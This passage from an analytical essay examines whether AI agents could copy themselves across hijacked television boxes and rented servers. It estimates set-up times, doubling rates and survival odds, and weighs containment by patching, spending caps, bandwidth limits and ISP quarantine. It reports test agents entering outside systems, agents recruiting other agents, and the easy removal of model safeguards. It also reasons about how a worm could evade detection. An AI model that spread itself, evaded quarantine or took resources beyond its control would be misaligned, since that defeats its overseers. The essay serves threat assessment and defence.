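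Anthropic also estimated that, running on the television boxes, the nine-billion-parameter model would take 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on a new host, and the model split across 15 boxes would take 71 to 150 hours. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take some 6,300 agent-years even at the fastest speed, and considers the threat impractical for now. That total is right, but a growing number of agents would share the work. If every agent set up another every 28 hours, reaching two million would take 21 doublings, or about 24 days (own calculation). A stronger reason to consider the threat impractical is that no small model has yet completed the whole process.

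Michael Bailey, who studies worms and botnets at Georgia Tech, thinks "self-replicating" is the wrong term for a model split across devices, because no device receives a full copy. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he says he expects a real version to put a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. By his reasoning, 15 infected devices that share one model are one agent, so an operator who counted devices would overstate the number of agents fifteenfold.

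Splitting a model across boxes also makes it fragile. Suppose each box has a 5 percent chance per day of being cleaned, unplugged or disconnected, and the agent stops if it loses any of its 15 boxes. It then has a 46 percent chance of surviving a day and about a 10 percent chance of surviving the 71 hours that its fastest set-up would take, so on average it would stop long before it had replaced itself (own calculation). Spare boxes would help it survive losses, but a given number of boxes would then support fewer agents.

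Anthropic projects that models of up to 30 billion parameters could reach the necessary level by the end of 2026. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Engadget he would have guessed the summer of 2027. The projection extends a trend in general ability, so it is only a rough guide to one particular skill. Agents could reach that level sooner if each generation learns from the last. IT-Administrator's *Billighardware als KI-Brutstätte* reports that success in the set-up tests rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent when agents passed notes on their failures to their successors.

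### What has happened outside laboratories

Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic says it has not yet seen a full rogue replicator. The two halves of the process have occurred separately. Kimwolf, a conventional botnet (a network of hijacked devices), infected more than two million devices, mostly television boxes like those in the tests, and AI agents have broken into real systems without permission. A passage in Pixel Envy's *Fuck Everything, Says Anthropic, We Have Three Models Hacking Infrastructure* says that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet and found three in which a model entered an outside organisation's live systems. That is about one in 47,000 runs (own calculation), and the passage does not mention any copying. In the Hugging Face incident, agents recruited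 other agents that OpenAI had started, but did not launch a population of their own elsewhere.

The idea that agents might obtain resources outside the operator's control came before the evidence for it. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considered agents that no person or organisation controls and found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying on a large scale. This was an argument about what future agents could do, and its conclusion did not mean that replication would be easy or likely. The later experiments support the argument for the technical steps, but none tested whether a population of agents could sustain itself for months while people tried to stop it.

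The leading companies gave replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues note that OpenAI moved it from a category that can delay a release to one for research, and that Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer lists it among the abilities that trigger stronger safeguards. In September 2026, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI might take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet within a year, according to *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (The Korea Times, 2026). Anthropic's own tests do not come close to showing this, as they did not show replication through commercial data centres, where most of the useful computing power is.

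Robert Wiblin reports that in 2026 METR studied unreleased models at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta and concluded that they had the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments inside these companies. Agents are easier to contain there than on strangers' machines because the company owns the computers. If it tracks usage, it can cap the resources each team's agents use and shut down whatever exceeds the cap.

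### What remains of a limit set in advance

Once agents can use other people's machines, no single resource limit covers all the machines they can use. Before an outbreak begins, owners and companies can still make it harder for agents to copy themselves, mainly by leaving fewer machines open to attack.

If an agent tries r machines a day at random, and a share s of them are weak enough to take over and able to run a copy, it makes rs copies a day. The population shrinks if the average agent is removed in less than 1/(rs) days. At 100 attempts a day with 1 percent of machines weak, defenders have one day on average. If only 0.05 percent are weak, they have 20 days, and the ten-day median detection time that Air and colleagues cite would be fast enough if removal followed at once (own calculation). Repairing machines in advance gives defenders more time for every later removal, but it cannot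 cap the number of agents below the number of weak machines that remain.

Repairs also have to be quick. Guan and colleagues included three machines whose flaws became public only after the worm's model had finished training. The worm read the public warnings and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A repair may not exist for household devices. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one. Rules for new products avoid this problem but take years to have full effect. The UK, for example, now bans easily guessed default passwords on connected devices.

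Protecting login details is a second kind of limit, because agents that can use someone else's account don't need to carry a model. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a replicator that would pay for a commercial model with stolen credentials. A spending cap on an account also limits what a thief can spend. Fifty stolen accounts capped at $100 a month would provide $5,000 a month, however many agents shared them (own calculation). That total isn't fixed, because each further account the agents steal adds another $100 a month.

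Companies that rent out computing power can check who their customers are and how they pay. These checks are more important now that the AI Security Institute has found that models are already good at obtaining computing power. A provider can also limit how fast a rented machine sends and receives data. At one gigabit per second, the 119 gigabytes of Palisade's model take 16 minutes to transfer, but at ten megabits per second they take more than 26 hours (own calculation). The lower limit would slow the spread considerably, but it would also slow down customers with a legitimate reason to move large files.

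Safeguards inside the model are a weaker option. According to Canal, practically all the methods published online for removing safeguards from a downloadable model work. A company that serves its own model can refuse requests or close accounts, but it can do neither when the model runs on the infected machines.

If all these measures fail, the hardware still limits what the agents can do. Anthropic estimated that a botnet the size of Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of the model Anthropic had split across 15 boxes. Together, the copies would have roughly the computing power of 40 H100 data-centre processors, so they could do little thinking despite their number. They might still do serious harm, since conventional botnets already do so by flooding websites with traffic, which requires no thinking.

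### Who could remove the copies

Purging also becomes harder without a single operator. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides deployments into three tiers by who governs the agents. In the first, one organisation controls every agent. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, so none can act on the whole environment alone. In the third, agents operate over public infrastructure with no central authority, and controls increasingly depend on shared institutions and collective action.

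Most of the purging models assume the first tier. A population on stolen machines belongs to the third tier, but only loosely, because Reid and colleagues assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents in an interaction. They include populations that replicate and capture shared infrastructure among the failures that concern them. They identify who can act on each risk, and where nobody can, but do not recommend policies.

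The four machines in Palisade's short chain belonged to three computing companies and were in four countries. To remove every copy, a defender would have had to find all four machines and get all three companies to act before the next copy appeared. A copy on any machine the defender missed could have started replicating again.

Owners who never act have the same effect on containment as agents that no search finds. If the owners of 10 percent of machines do nothing, the copies there can keep multiplying however fast other owners remove theirs. Someone else would have to gain access to the neglected machines or disconnect them.

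Internet providers are probably best placed to contain agents on household devices, because they can see the traffic and restrict the connection without touching the device. After the Mirai botnet of 2016, providers quarantined infected connections and notified the customers, which cleaned up 92 percent of infections within 14 days, compared with 74 percent without notification, according to IT-Administrator. If a constant share of the remaining infections was removed each day, those figures correspond to half-lives of 3.8 and 7.2 days (own calculation).

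A quarantine with a half-life of 3.8 days might be just too slow to contain a small-model worm. If agents running the nine-billion-parameter model set up successors at the estimated speed and 45 percent of attempts succeeded, their number would double every 2.2 to 4 days. The quarantine would contain them only at the slow end of this range. If inherited notes raised the success rate to 84 percent, the number would double every 1.3 to 2.4 days, and the quarantine would fail across the whole range (own calculation). These estimates leave out the time an agent needs to find and enter a device, which would slow the worm's spread, and the time a provider needs to notice an infection, which would delay the quarantine.

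The worm's large files would shorten the second delay. A provider could notice the unusual traffic when a television box receives a model of several gigabytes and then communicates constantly with other boxes. An agent could spread more slowly to attract less attention, but that would give providers more time. Providers would still need authority to restrict a customer's connection, and those in other countries would have to restrict connections too.
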